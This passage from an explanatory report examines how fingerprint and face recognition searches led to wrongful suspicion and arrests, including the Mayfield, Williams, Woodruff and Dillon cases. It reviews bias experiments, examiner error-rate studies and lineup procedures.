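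In early May journalists began asking about an American suspect, and the FBI feared that Mayfield would flee. Agents arrested him on 6 May as a *material witness*, a status that lets a court detain, without charge, someone whose testimony matters to a case. The judge then appointed an outside examiner, Kenneth Moses, whom Mayfield's lawyers had picked from three the FBI Laboratory had recommended. On 19 May Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's.

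On the same day, Spanish police told the FBI that they had matched the fingerprint to the right middle finger of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose prints they held because of an immigration violation. Daoud's finger also matched the upper left area that had troubled Wieners. The judge released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI withdrew its identification four days later.

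### How four examiners made the same mistake

Mayfield's fingerprint was extremely similar to Daoud's. Ten of the points that the FBI used to identify Mayfield also matched Daoud's finger, in roughly the same positions and with the same number of ridges between them. The Inspector General found no published example of prints from two people that shared more than eight or nine points.

Such a resemblance would be very unlikely if detectives had found Mayfield by other means. It is less surprising after a search of about 470 million fingers for the closest likeness. Daoud was not in the FBI's gallery, so none of the 20 candidates had left the print. Ken Smith, an examiner who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints of false identifications, told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications and that all but one began with a computer search. His count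 can't be used to calculate an error rate because it leaves out correct identifications, but it fits the evidence from face matching that large galleries produce lookalikes that are harder to tell apart.

The ten shared points were not enough for Green, who charted 15. Daoud's finger later showed how many of the 15 he had read correctly:

| Points that Green charted as matching Mayfield | Number |
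|---|---|
| Real, and of the type he recorded | 3 |
| Real, but of another type, such as a split ridge recorded as a ridge ending | 7 |
| Absent from Daoud's finger | 5 |

Green had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear print to the unclear one from the bag. The best evidence is that he marked seven points for the computer search before seeing any candidate, then changed the type or position of five of them after seeing Mayfield's print, each time to fit it better. Four of those five had originally been correct. The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. It resembles the anchoring found in face review, but here the anchor was the candidate's print rather than a label or score.

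The examiners also relied on pores, tiny dots and the shapes of ridge edges, which can look different each time the same finger touches a surface. Wieners found one pair of dots very persuasive. The pair appeared in one of Mayfield's recorded prints but not in another that the army had taken the same day, and nothing like it appeared in Daoud's prints.

Under FBI practice, a single difference between two prints ruled out a match unless the examiner had a valid explanation for it. The examiners had an explanation for every difference, and each was plausible on its own, but accepting all of them required too many coincidences. If five independent explanations each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 33%. The evidence also contradicted the most important explanation, that part of the print came from a separate touch, because the ridges continued across the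 gap and the pressure was the same on both sides.

Mayfield's religion played no part in the original match because the examiners did not know it then, but they had learned it by the time of the Spanish report. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical of the match if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. The Inspector General concluded that the laboratory failed to reconsider mainly because the prints were so similar and it was confident in its own examiners, but that Mayfield's religion and his terrorist client probably contributed.

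### Whether knowing the first answer misled the verifiers

The FBI asked an international panel of fingerprint experts to study the error, and some of them called the verification "tainted" because Massey and Wieners knew Green's conclusion. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude that this knowledge had influenced them. Massey had declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning. Moses had made the same mistake, although he was under no pressure to agree with FBI colleagues.

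Moses's error is weak evidence on this point, however, because he knew the FBI's conclusion when he judged the prints, even though he did not work for the FBI. He later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Wieners said that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his own review.

The resemblance might also have fooled a blind verifier, one who did not know the first examiner's conclusion. And examiners who do know an earlier conclusion can still reject it. The Spanish examiners had heard the FBI's whole argument before their second look, and they still disagreed.

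The laboratory's routine is more worrying than this one verification. Wieners had been a unit chief since 2001, and his unit had made thousands of identifications, but in that time he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. The first examiners may have been so careful that there were no errors to catch, but the Inspector General thought it might also mean that verification was a weak check.

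Some panel members blamed the error on too much faith in the computer. The Inspector General rejected this explanation because Green had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. Green also chose the fourth candidate, not the first, so he was not simply accepting the software's ranking.

### Dror's experiments on context and list order

Itiel Dror, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, tested whether outside information could change what fingerprint examiners decide. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* recounts how Charlton, a police fingerprint expert who edited a journal for the profession, told Dror not to waste his time. Five experts had agreed to take part without knowing when the test would come. Dror gave each of them a pair of prints that the same expert had matched years earlier in a real case, but said it was the FBI's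 mistaken match from Madrid. Most of the five no longer called it a match.

Dror and Charlton then gave examiners more of their own old cases, this time telling them that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements, and the effect was stronger on difficult prints.

These experiments were small, and the story in the first was an unusually strong hint. That story pushed examiners towards rejecting a true match, so the result shows that context can sway them but not that it leads them to declare false matches. Examiners also sometimes change their answers without any new context, especially in borderline cases, which may explain some of the 17%. Even so, a confession is not evidence of whether two prints are alike, and it should not affect the comparison.

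In a larger experiment in 2012, Dror and colleagues changed the position of the matching print in candidate lists, then gave 23 examiners 3,680 of these lists, each with 15 prints, as part of their normal casework. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top. They were also more likely to identify it wrongly, even when the correct print was further down the same list. The order also affected how often they missed the correct print. This effect cannot easily explain the choice of Mayfield, whose print was fourth on the list, but it is a risk in every search where examiners can see the ranking.

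### How often examiners are wrong

Before the Mayfield case, nobody had measured fingerprint examiners' error rates on a large scale. The FBI then backed a *black box study*, in which researchers give examiners pairs of prints that they already know to be matches or non-matches, and record only the examiners' conclusions, not how they reached them. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) describes how the study still influences the way American courts and laboratories view forensic testimony.

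In that study, published in 2011, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of fingerprints from a pool of 744. They wrongly identified 0.1% of the pairs that came from different fingers and wrongly excluded 7.5% of those that came from the same finger. Only five examiners made a false identification, and other examiners who judged the same pairs caught all of these errors.

The FBI has since replaced its search system with one that has a larger gallery and finds closer lookalikes. A new study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), by Hicklin and colleagues, therefore used prints that the new system had returned. Each of 156 examiners received 80 non-mated and 20 mated pairs. They gave 14,224 usable responses:

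| Examiner's answer | Mated pairs | Non-mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (same person) | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion (different people) | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger gallery had raised the rate of false identifications. Examiners made 23 false identifications, 13 of them by one participant, according to the notes to a podcast episode, *Noblis-FBI Black Box 2 Fingerprint Study*. That participant wrongly identified at least 16% of the non-mated pairs they received, while the other 155 examiners made ten such errors in total. The average rate of 0.2% therefore doesn't represent the typical examiner or the worst one.

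The rate also covers only one comparison, while a search returns a list of candidates. If each of 20 innocent candidates carried a 0.2% risk, an examiner who compared them all would make a false identification in about 4% of searches, or about 2% if the rate left out the one error-prone participant. The true risk is probably lower, because candidates near the bottom of a list are usually easier to exclude, but it is higher than the risk for a single comparison.

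No two examiners made the same false identification. On average, about 47 examiners judged each pair, so for each mistake, dozens of others judged the same pair without making it. This is good evidence for a second opinion, provided that the second examiner, like these participants, does not know what anyone else has decided. In the Mayfield case, each examiner knew the earlier answer, and three further reviews upheld the false identification. The difference may be due to that knowledge or to exceptionally similar prints, and one case is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

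### Inconclusive answers and known tests

The error rate depends heavily on what researchers do with inconclusive answers. The same responses support all of these figures:

| Method of counting | Error rate, non-mated pairs | Error rate, mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions as a share of all answers | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Wrong conclusions as a share of identifications and exclusions | 0.3% | 6.3% |
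| Inconclusive answers counted as errors, "no value" left out | 15.8% | 25.7% |

The last row is a poor measure of danger to innocent people, since nobody should be arrested over an inconclusive comparison. The first row is also flawed, because examiners can lower their error rate in a test by answering "inconclusive" on hard pairs. Suppose an examiner's casework includes 1,000 non-mated pairs, 100 of them difficult. The examiner decides every one and makes five false identifications, an error rate of 0.5%. In a test with the same mix, the examiner answers "inconclusive" on 80 of the difficult pairs and makes one false identification, so the measured rate is only 0.1%.

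*Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (2020) also attributes examiners' disagreements partly to differences in how much similarity they require before committing to a conclusion. In a study reported by CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, the poorest prints were three times as likely as good ones to lead to an inconclusive answer. A test with clearer prints than a laboratory usually receives would give that laboratory little idea of its own error rate.

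Participants in these studies knew they were taking a test. The newest study, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), invited practising examiners to volunteer. Volunteers may be better than average, and people who know that researchers are checking may take more care or answer "inconclusive" more often. Busy examiners might instead rush through a test that affects no real case, which could make them look less accurate than they are in casework. Undark (2026) reports a similar dispute about firearms examiners, in which the forensic scientist Todd Weller criticised a comparison between blind tests across many agencies and testing inside one laboratory as "comparing apples to oranges". Hiding test cases in ordinary casework prevents examiners' knowledge of the test from affecting the results, but results from a single laboratory may not apply elsewhere.

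An easy test can also fail to detect the problem. In the summer after the Mayfield error, Green, Wieners and Massey all passed an outside proficiency test without a mistake and successfully completed a training exercise with 1,068 comparisons. These results showed that they were competent with ordinary prints, but gave little indication of how they would handle another non-matching print as similar as Mayfield's.

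### Changing the order of work

The Inspector General's recommendations, together with those of the FBI's own review teams, amount to a procedure for keeping each judgement separate from the information that could distort it:

1. The examiner studies the unknown print alone and records the position and, where it is clear, the type of each feature.
2. After a computer search, the examiner looks briefly through the candidates. If one deserves a full comparison, the examiner puts that person's print aside and completes the record of the unknown print.
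3. The examiner then compares the two, and records the similarities, the differences and the explanation for each difference. Features that the examiner noticed only after seeing the candidate's print carry less weight.
4. A second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first conclusion.
5. If the two disagree, examiners who have not seen the case start again.

The first three steps would have exposed Green's changes. He could still have altered five of his seven points, but he would have had to explain why he first saw them differently. Step two is a compromise, because full notes on every searched print would waste time when most searches identify nobody. But even a brief look at a candidate may influence the notes that follow.

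Psychologists call this way of controlling what an examiner knows, and when, *linear sequential unmasking*. It applies to the case file as well as the prints, because an examiner can compare ridges without knowing whether a suspect has confessed, has a criminal record or has an alibi, even though a detective may need that information. Some fingerprint examiners also want candidate lists shuffled and shown without scores, as researchers have proposed for face searches. This would prevent the effect of list order that Dror found.

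Blind verification is hard to arrange when a laboratory verifies only its identifications, because the second examiner can infer the first one's conclusion from the request. The FBI's review team proposed one blind verification per report, with decoy prints added and up to 10% of the packages containing no identification. The Inspector General objected that verifiers would recognise the blind check and might relax during the others. He recommended mixing non-matching prints into a small share of all verifications, and having someone other than the first examiner choose them.

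By 2011 the FBI Laboratory had adopted part of this. The Inspector General's follow-up, quoted in Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*, lists separate records of the analysis and the comparison, a fixed order of work, and blind verification in certain cases, including those that depend on a single identification.

### Examiners' objections

Some examiners doubted that experts needed protection from bias. Charlton was one of them until he saw the results of Dror's first experiment, which Pacific Standard describes as a "jaw-dropper" for him. A better argument against such protection is that false identifications are rare. When the FBI later re-examined cases that depended on one print found by a computer search, it found no other false positives. That result is reassuring about the laboratory's past work, but it cannot show how often future searches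 will return the wrong person's print with a resemblance as close as Mayfield's.

Examiners can also object that going back to the unknown print is a legitimate part of the job, because a clear print may help them understand a smudge they had misread. A ban on revision would keep them from correcting such mistakes. The recommended procedure allows revision as long as the record shows which features they saw first and they give less weight to any they add later.

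The most practical objection is the extra work involved. The Inspector General accepted that fuller records would slow the laboratory down, and that it would need more staff or fewer cases. One of his consultants also doubted that laboratories could find enough decoys, because it is rare for prints from different people to be hard to tell apart. Computer searches may have eased that problem, since each one returns the most similar prints in a huge gallery, but someone must still establish that the decoys come from different people.

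A laboratory that cannot apply the full procedure to every print can reserve it for the riskiest cases. The Inspector General suggested a second independent verification when a computer search produced the suspect and only one print points to that person. When several prints from a scene match the same person, a chance resemblance is a much less likely explanation. Green had compared the other Madrid prints, including the second one from the bag, with Mayfield's, and none matched.

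## Detroit's photo lineups built from face searches

Everyone who confirmed the match to Brandon Mayfield was judging the same fingerprints. After a face search, police can turn to a witness who has different information because they saw the culprit. They usually show the witness a *photo lineup*, in which the suspect's photograph appears among photographs of people known to be innocent, called *fillers*. In Detroit, this procedure failed to protect Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff. In each case, police sought an arrest warrant based only on a false face match and a mistaken choice from a lineup, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Woodruff's lawsuit.

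### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018, a man took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security camera filmed him from above in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. *Expert Witness Report* (King, 2023) uses police records and testimony to reconstruct the search that followed. King, a face recognition researcher, was working for Williams's lawyers, but most of his facts come from the police.

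Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police, where an examiner chose one as the probe image. King estimates that the face in it measured 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. At about that resolution, the untrained people in Merino and colleagues' experiment judged only about three in five pairs correctly. King knew of no large-scale test of face recognition software on faces that small.

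The examiner searched a gallery of about 49 million photographs, including mugshots and current and expired driving licences. The system ran two algorithms, apparently without an effective threshold, and each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, ranked ninth on one list, and he did not appear on the other. Neither algorithm returned his current licence photograph, which was also in the gallery.

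The missing photograph was a warning that the match might be wrong. Two good photographs of the real thief should both have resembled the still, whereas a chance resemblance may depend on a single picture. Argueta and colleagues cite research suggesting that when a top candidate's other photographs rank low, the person in the probe image may not be in the gallery. Williams's absence from the other list is weaker evidence, because that algorithm dated from about 2011 and King doubts that it could handle such a poor image.

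The examiner compared 13 features of the two faces. Eight were at least partly hidden in the still, and she recorded the other five (eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair) as apparently consistent. She rated the still's quality "poor". A supervisor who saw only the still and Williams's photograph approved the match four minutes after receiving them. The report to Detroit included a warning in capital letters that the match was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest.

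At least one salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which sets out Williams's allegations against the police. But Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. In July 2019, Detective Donald Bussa instead arranged a lineup for Katherine Johnston, who worked for the shop's security contractor. She had seen the thief only in the video that police already had. She brought a still from that video and compared it with the six photographs in the lineup.

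In *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (2023), Kovera, a psychologist working for Williams's lawyers, points out that Johnston was matching faces rather than remembering one. Kovera cites an experiment in which people compared a man standing in front of them with ten photographs of other men. About 38% wrongly picked a photograph.

Police had also told Johnston that a face search had produced a suspect, and Bussa, who knew which photograph was the suspect's, stayed in the room. Johnston took seven minutes to choose Williams. In the studies Kovera cites, accurate witnesses tended to decide faster than inaccurate ones, and the cutoff that best separated the two groups was never more than 36 seconds. But those studies tested memory, so the cutoff may not apply to someone comparing pictures side by side.

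Johnston knew no more about the thief than the state police examiner did. Detroit police were supposed to treat the examiner's judgement only as a lead, but they accepted Johnston's judgement of the same footage as an identification.

Bussa wrote in the warrant request that face recognition "came back with a hit" and that Johnston had picked Williams from a lineup. According to the ACLU complaint, Bussa did not mention that she had never seen the thief. Police arrested Williams outside his home on 9 January 2020, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. Four days after the arrest, the detective on the case concluded that Williams was not the man in the video, and the charge was later dropped. Detroit settled his lawsuit for $300,000, according to the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*.

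### The arrest of Porcha Woodruff

The witness in Woodruff's case had met the culprit. In January 2023, he told Detroit police that he had spent several hours with a woman he did not know, and that an associate of hers had then stolen his car at gunpoint. The next day a woman returned his phone to a petrol station, where a camera filmed her wearing a hat. Police used a still from that video to search a gallery of arrest photographs. An analyst chose Woodruff from the 73 candidates, and two colleagues approved the choice.

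The victim picked Woodruff from a lineup of six photographs and said he recognised her from their hours together. He had also told police that he had been drinking, had passed out and might have been drugged. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes her lineup photograph as an eight-year-old mugshot, not the picture the search had returned. Argueta and colleagues call it an old driving-licence photograph.

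Michigan Public (2025) reports that police arrested Woodruff on 16 February as she was getting her children ready for school and jailed her for ten hours. She was eight months pregnant. The victim had not described a pregnant woman, and the woman in the video did not look pregnant. LaShauntia Oliver, the officer in charge of the case, realised as soon as she saw Woodruff that police had the wrong person, but could not cancel the warrant herself. The case against Woodruff ended in March.

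Before the lineup, police had another lead from a man they had found driving the stolen car. When they showed him a picture of the woman, he called her "Trinidad", the name the victim had given, and said she was a Facebook friend. He was identifying someone he knew, so his information did not depend on the face search.

### Why the lineup repeats the search

A lineup should contain one suspect and at least five fillers, chosen so that the suspect does not stand out, according to *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*. Suppose police suspect a man because his phone was near the crime. If he is innocent, there is no reason to expect him to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. A witness who guesses will pick him about one time in six, so a witness who picks him adds evidence against him.

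A face search removes that protection. The software selects the suspect from a huge gallery because he resembles the culprit, and an officer then looks for fillers who resemble the suspect. If the suspect is innocent, he probably looks more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup does. Even a witness with a good memory may choose him because of that resemblance.

The loss of likeness can be estimated. Many face algorithms compare templates using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical templates and around zero for unrelated ones. Suppose the innocent suspect scores 0.4 against the culprit, and a filler scores 0.4 against the suspect. If the filler resembles the culprit only through the suspect, then on average:

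filler's similarity to culprit = 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

An officer who has never seen the culprit may think this lineup is fair, because every filler looks like the suspect. Researchers check for bias by giving people who did not see the crime a description of the culprit and asking them to pick out the suspect. *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups* reports that short descriptions can hide substantial bias. This check could easily miss a close facial resemblance between the suspect and the culprit, because such a resemblance is hard to describe.

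The fillers in Detroit's lineups may have resembled the culprit even less than this calculation suggests. A detective who worked on Williams's case testified that fillers came from "photos that we had saved, lots of photos of people".

The victim in Woodruff's case had seen the woman's face for hours, so he had information of his own, but his choice was not independent of the search. The search had already selected Woodruff because she looked like the woman in the video, and he was judging that same likeness from memory. If the search and the lineup both point to one person, an officer may count them as two separate pieces of evidence when they are mostly the same evidence.

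### The Notre Dame lineup experiment

Argueta, King and colleagues tested whether searching a larger gallery makes witnesses more likely to pick an innocent lookalike. They gave six lineups to each of 104 students at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana.

All the photographs were mugshots of Black men. The researchers chose eight men to play the culprit and searched for each one in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs. They excluded the culprit's own pictures, so the top-ranked face was always a lookalike.

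Students first learned the culprit's face by holding one photograph of him and sorting eight more into pictures of him and pictures of other men. They had to sort all eight correctly before continuing. After a minute's break, they saw six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit. One photograph showed either the culprit or a lookalike, and the other five were fillers. The fillers stayed the same whichever gallery the lookalike came from. Students who picked someone rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

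The results cover 622 trials, each of which was one student's judgement of one lineup:

| Person in the lineup with the fillers | Trials | Picked that person | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence in a pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Lookalike from 500 | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
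| Lookalike from 24,000 | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

Students picked the lookalike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the lookalikes from the two smaller galleries, and both differences were statistically significant. Results for the two smaller galleries were almost the same. Leaving out trials in which students changed their minds made little difference.

The evidence is weaker for Argueta and colleagues' conclusion that confidence in wrong choices rises with gallery size. Students were more confident with the largest gallery than with the middle one, but not reliably more confident than with the smallest. The averages also include students who picked fillers, so they do not measure confidence in the lookalikes alone.

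Filler choices also complicate the main result. The share of students who correctly picked nobody was 22 percentage points lower with the largest gallery than with the smallest. More students picked the lookalike, which accounted for 12 of those points, and more picked fillers, which accounted for the other ten. A closer lookalike is not an obvious reason to pick a filler, so these students may have been more willing to choose someone whatever the faces looked like. Only students in the experiment's second phase saw lookalikes from the largest gallery, and none of their lineups contained the culprit. But the rise in filler choices was not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

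One way to allow for this is to count only the trials in which students picked someone. The lookalike then received 20% of the choices with either of the smaller galleries and 32% with the largest. If all six faces were equally likely to be picked, the figure would be 17%. Students still picked the lookalike from the largest gallery more often than that, but the effect is smaller than in the headline figures, and the rise from 20% to 32% is borderline statistically significant.

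The experiment also had only eight culprits, six of whom appeared in the largest-gallery condition. The 20.2% figure therefore depends on six lookalikes, each judged about 17 times, and one unusually close resemblance could have raised it considerably. The researchers tested only one demographic group, and all the witnesses were students.

The largest gallery came from a different release of the dataset, so it differed from the others in more than size. The lookalikes' average cosine similarity to the culprits rose from 0.18 to 0.25 when the gallery grew tenfold, then to 0.41 when it grew only about fivefold. The change of release may have contributed to the second increase.

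Other features of the experiment may have made it easier than a real case. Participants studied several photographs of the culprit and saw a lineup a minute later, which few witnesses do. The researchers chose fillers who resembled the culprit, which police often cannot do well from a poor still. The gallery in Williams's case was about 2,000 times as large as the largest one in the experiment, so it probably contained much closer lookalikes.

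The students saw the software's first choice, whereas an examiner selected Williams, whom the software had ranked ninth. Argueta and colleagues doubt that an examiner's selection would remove the effect, because all the top candidates from a huge gallery tend to resemble the culprit. It could even strengthen the effect, because an examiner who searches hundreds of faces for the most convincing one may find the lookalike most likely to convince a witness as well.

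### How much a witness's choice adds

The value of a witness's choice depends on how much more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one:

odds of guilt after the choice = odds before × (rate at which witnesses pick the culprit ÷ rate at which they pick an innocent suspect)

In the experiment, students picked the culprit 54.9% of the time. That was 6.7 times their rate of picking the lookalike for the smallest gallery and 2.7 times for the largest. The next table applies these ratios to suspects with different pre-lineup chances of being guilty.

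| Chance of guilt before the lineup | After a witness picks the suspect, smallest gallery | After a witness picks the suspect, largest gallery |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 23% |
| 50% | 87% | 73% |
| 90% | 98% | 96% |

The suspect's probability of guilt before the lineup matters more than the size of the gallery. If there is already strong evidence against the suspect, a witness's choice leaves little doubt, whatever the gallery's size. But if the only other evidence is a weak face match, the person the witness picks is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

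Nobody knows the right starting figure for Williams, but a ninth-place candidate from a poor-quality still image probably belongs near the top of the table, if not above it. Johnston's choice should have raised his chance of guilt by less than the table shows, because she had not seen the thief.

### Requiring other evidence before a lineup

In 2020, a panel selected by the American Psychology-Law Society therefore recommended that police have evidence-based grounds to suspect someone of the specific crime before holding a lineup. The society adopted the recommendation as policy. The American Law Institute, a body of legal experts, gives similar advice. Indiana's legislature and Detroit's police have since required more than a face match before a lineup.

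Kovera explains that the rule raises the proportion of lineups in which the suspect is guilty. She also cites research in which officers with weak evidence often overestimated the chance that a suspect was guilty.

This rule might have stopped the investigation of Williams before Johnston saw his photograph. Bussa believed the same thief had probably stolen from other shops, and police had a licence plate linked to those thefts. According to the ACLU complaint, nothing connected the plate to Williams.

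Police can reply that a lineup checks the face search and can protect innocent people. Even with the largest gallery, about four in five students did not pick the lookalike. Fillers also help expose unreliable witnesses, because police know that anyone who picks one is wrong. Kovera cites results from nearly 17,000 real witnesses, in which almost 40% of those who picked someone chose a filler. In some thefts, police may have only a video and a witness, so requiring other evidence could end the investigation.

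Oliver argued more narrowly in court that the victim's identification supported *probable cause*, the legal standard for an arrest. The victim had spent hours with the culprit, so he was a far better witness than Johnston.

These arguments support using lineups to question a face match more than they support arresting someone a witness picks. If a suspect has a 50% chance of guilt before the lineup, the experiment's results for the largest gallery imply that the chance falls to about 36% when the witness does not pick the suspect and rises to 73% when the witness does. Not being picked is therefore a reason to doubt the suspect's guilt but does not clear them, while being picked still leaves more than one chance in four that they are innocent.

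After Woodruff's arrest became public, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that a lineup straight after a face search could be tainted, according to the ACLU brief. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against Oliver. She called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but did not decide whether the face search had tainted the lineup, because Woodruff's lawyer had not adopted that argument.

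Police could reduce the bias by taking fillers from the same candidate list as the suspect. Every face would then have been selected for its likeness to the culprit, so an innocent suspect would stand out less. But witnesses might also find it harder to recognise a guilty one. Argueta and colleagues describe earlier work by Bergold and Heaton, in which fillers chosen from a larger database could look so much like the suspect that witnesses picked the fillers more often. Closer fillers would also give no new information to a witness like Johnston, who could rely only on the video.

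## Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida and the rules on confirming a match

Detroit police had little evidence about their suspects beyond a face match and a witness's identification. In Florida, Robert Dillon's lawyers say, the officer who sought a warrant for his arrest also had evidence suggesting Dillon was not the culprit, and left it out of the warrant application.

Dillon, a crab fisherman, is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the sheriff of Jacksonville. Most of the public detail comes from the ACLU's amended complaint of July 2026, which gives his side of the case and has not been tested at trial. Some of its claims quote police notes or the warrant. His lawyers make others "upon information and belief", which means that Dillon has reason to think they are true but cannot yet document them.

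### From a phone picture to a "93% match"

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under 12 whether she wanted to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and the man left. The next morning, an officer watched the security footage and took two photos of the computer screen with his phone. The photos show little detail, and the man's face is partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

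Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, sent images of the man to neighbouring agencies. Dillon's lawyers believe he sent the phone pictures, although he had the footage itself. Photographing a screen adds glare and distorts the colours of a picture that may already be poor. According to forensic guidance cited by the ACLU, face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and may need more in bad conditions. No measurement of the probe image in Dillon's case is public.

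James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran the search. On 15 December he emailed the result to O'Connell, who noted "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon's lawyers believe Walters did not say how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored, and did not warn that the result was only a lead. Without the other scores, O'Connell could not have known whether Dillon stood out or was one of many candidates scoring around 93%.

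It is also unclear which system produced the match. The ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), the first version of the lawsuit, named FACES, a Florida database that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs. In 2022, FACES held more than 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driving-licence photographs. The amended complaint does not name the system, and Pinellas County's sheriff is no longer a defendant.

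### Evidence for and against Dillon

O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. By Dillon's account, O'Connell said he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage, and was "convinced it was you". Dillon replied that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and had never been to Jacksonville Beach, only passed its exit on the highway. He also mentioned a scar running from his hairline to his nose. When he rang the Fort Myers and Jacksonville Beach police to ask about the call, employees at both told him it sounded like a hoax or scam. According to the ACLU, O'Connell's file contains no record of his conversation with Dillon.

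On 10 January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to Brenda Wilson, the restaurant's manager. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Her choice was not independent of the search, but unlike the witness in the Williams case, she had seen the culprit in person. She was working on the night of the incident and knew him as a regular customer, although she had been busy and had not heard everything he said to the girl.

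Wilson described the man as a regular, which is hard to reconcile with her choice of Dillon, who lived about five hours' drive away. Police could have investigated this, but Dillon's lawyers believe that O'Connell never looked for footage of the man's earlier visits or asked McDonald's for payment or app records that might have identified him. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl.

O'Connell made one check that did not depend on comparing faces. He asked for licence plate reader records of Dillon's two vehicles for the day of the incident and the days before and after. The cameras had recorded neither vehicle anywhere in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach.

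That result does not prove Dillon's innocence, because he could have travelled in another car or the cameras could have missed his. Suppose the cameras would record a visiting car 60% of the time, and that Dillon, if guilty, was as likely to use another car as his own. The search would then find nothing 70% of the time if he was guilty, and every time if he had stayed at home. The negative result therefore lowers the odds of his guilt by only 30%.

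The distance is much stronger evidence. A lookalike from a statewide gallery could live anywhere in Florida, but few regular customers live 300 miles from a restaurant. Suppose 2% of the restaurant's regulars live that far away, and 30% of the people in the gallery do. The table combines these assumptions with a 10% starting chance that Dillon was the culprit, and with the results for the largest gallery in the Notre Dame lineup experiment.

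| Evidence | Effect on the odds of guilt | Chance that Dillon was the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Face match | Starting assumption | 10% |
| Manager picks him from the lineup | × 2.7 | 23% |
| Plate readers find neither vehicle | × 0.7 | 17% |
| Culprit is a regular, but Dillon lives 300 miles away | × 1/15 | 1.4% |

Wilson had seen the man several times, so her choice may deserve more weight than a student's. If it multiplied the odds by ten, the final figure would still be about 5%. The warrant request included the evidence in the first two rows but omitted that in the last two. A judge who misread "93% match" as a 93% chance of guilt and then took the lineup into account would have reached 97%.

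### The warrant and the arrest

The case file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when O'Connell requested a warrant. A judge signed it the next day. In the request, O'Connell repeated the "93% match" and wrote that Wilson had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". This presented the match and Wilson's choice as two findings, although both relied on the same resemblance.

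According to the ACLU, O'Connell did not tell the judge about:

- the licence plate search
- Wilson's description of the man as a regular, or the distance to Dillon's home
- Dillon's denial and his scar
- the poor quality of the probe image
- his own department's rule that a match is only a lead

He also called the lineup "sequential", meaning the witness sees one photograph at a time. Wilson had first seen the photographs that way, but the officer then showed her all six together. A witness who can compare the photographs may pick whichever looks most like the culprit, even if none is a good match.

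A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife on 26 August. Dillon spent the night in custody, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out on bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

The defendants have offered only brief public explanations. Jacksonville Beach police said only the State Attorney's Office, the local prosecutors, could decide whether to proceed with a warrant. That is a poor defence if the prosecutors received the same incomplete account as the judge. T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff, said that if someone brought him a face recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The Pinellas sheriff's office said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause from a search result alone.

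Dillon's lawyers argue that O'Connell misled the judge knowingly or recklessly, and that no reasonable judge would have signed an accurate request. O'Connell could answer that he had more than a search result, because a manager who knew the culprit by sight had identified Dillon with complete confidence. He could also say that the plate search did not clear anyone. He would have more trouble explaining why he did not mention that the culprit was a regular and that Dillon lived 300 miles away.

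### Why "investigative lead only" is not enough

Jacksonville Beach police already had a written policy against relying on a FACES match alone. Under that policy, FACES results are "strictly investigative leads", and officers must act on "the agency's own identity determination and not solely" on those results.

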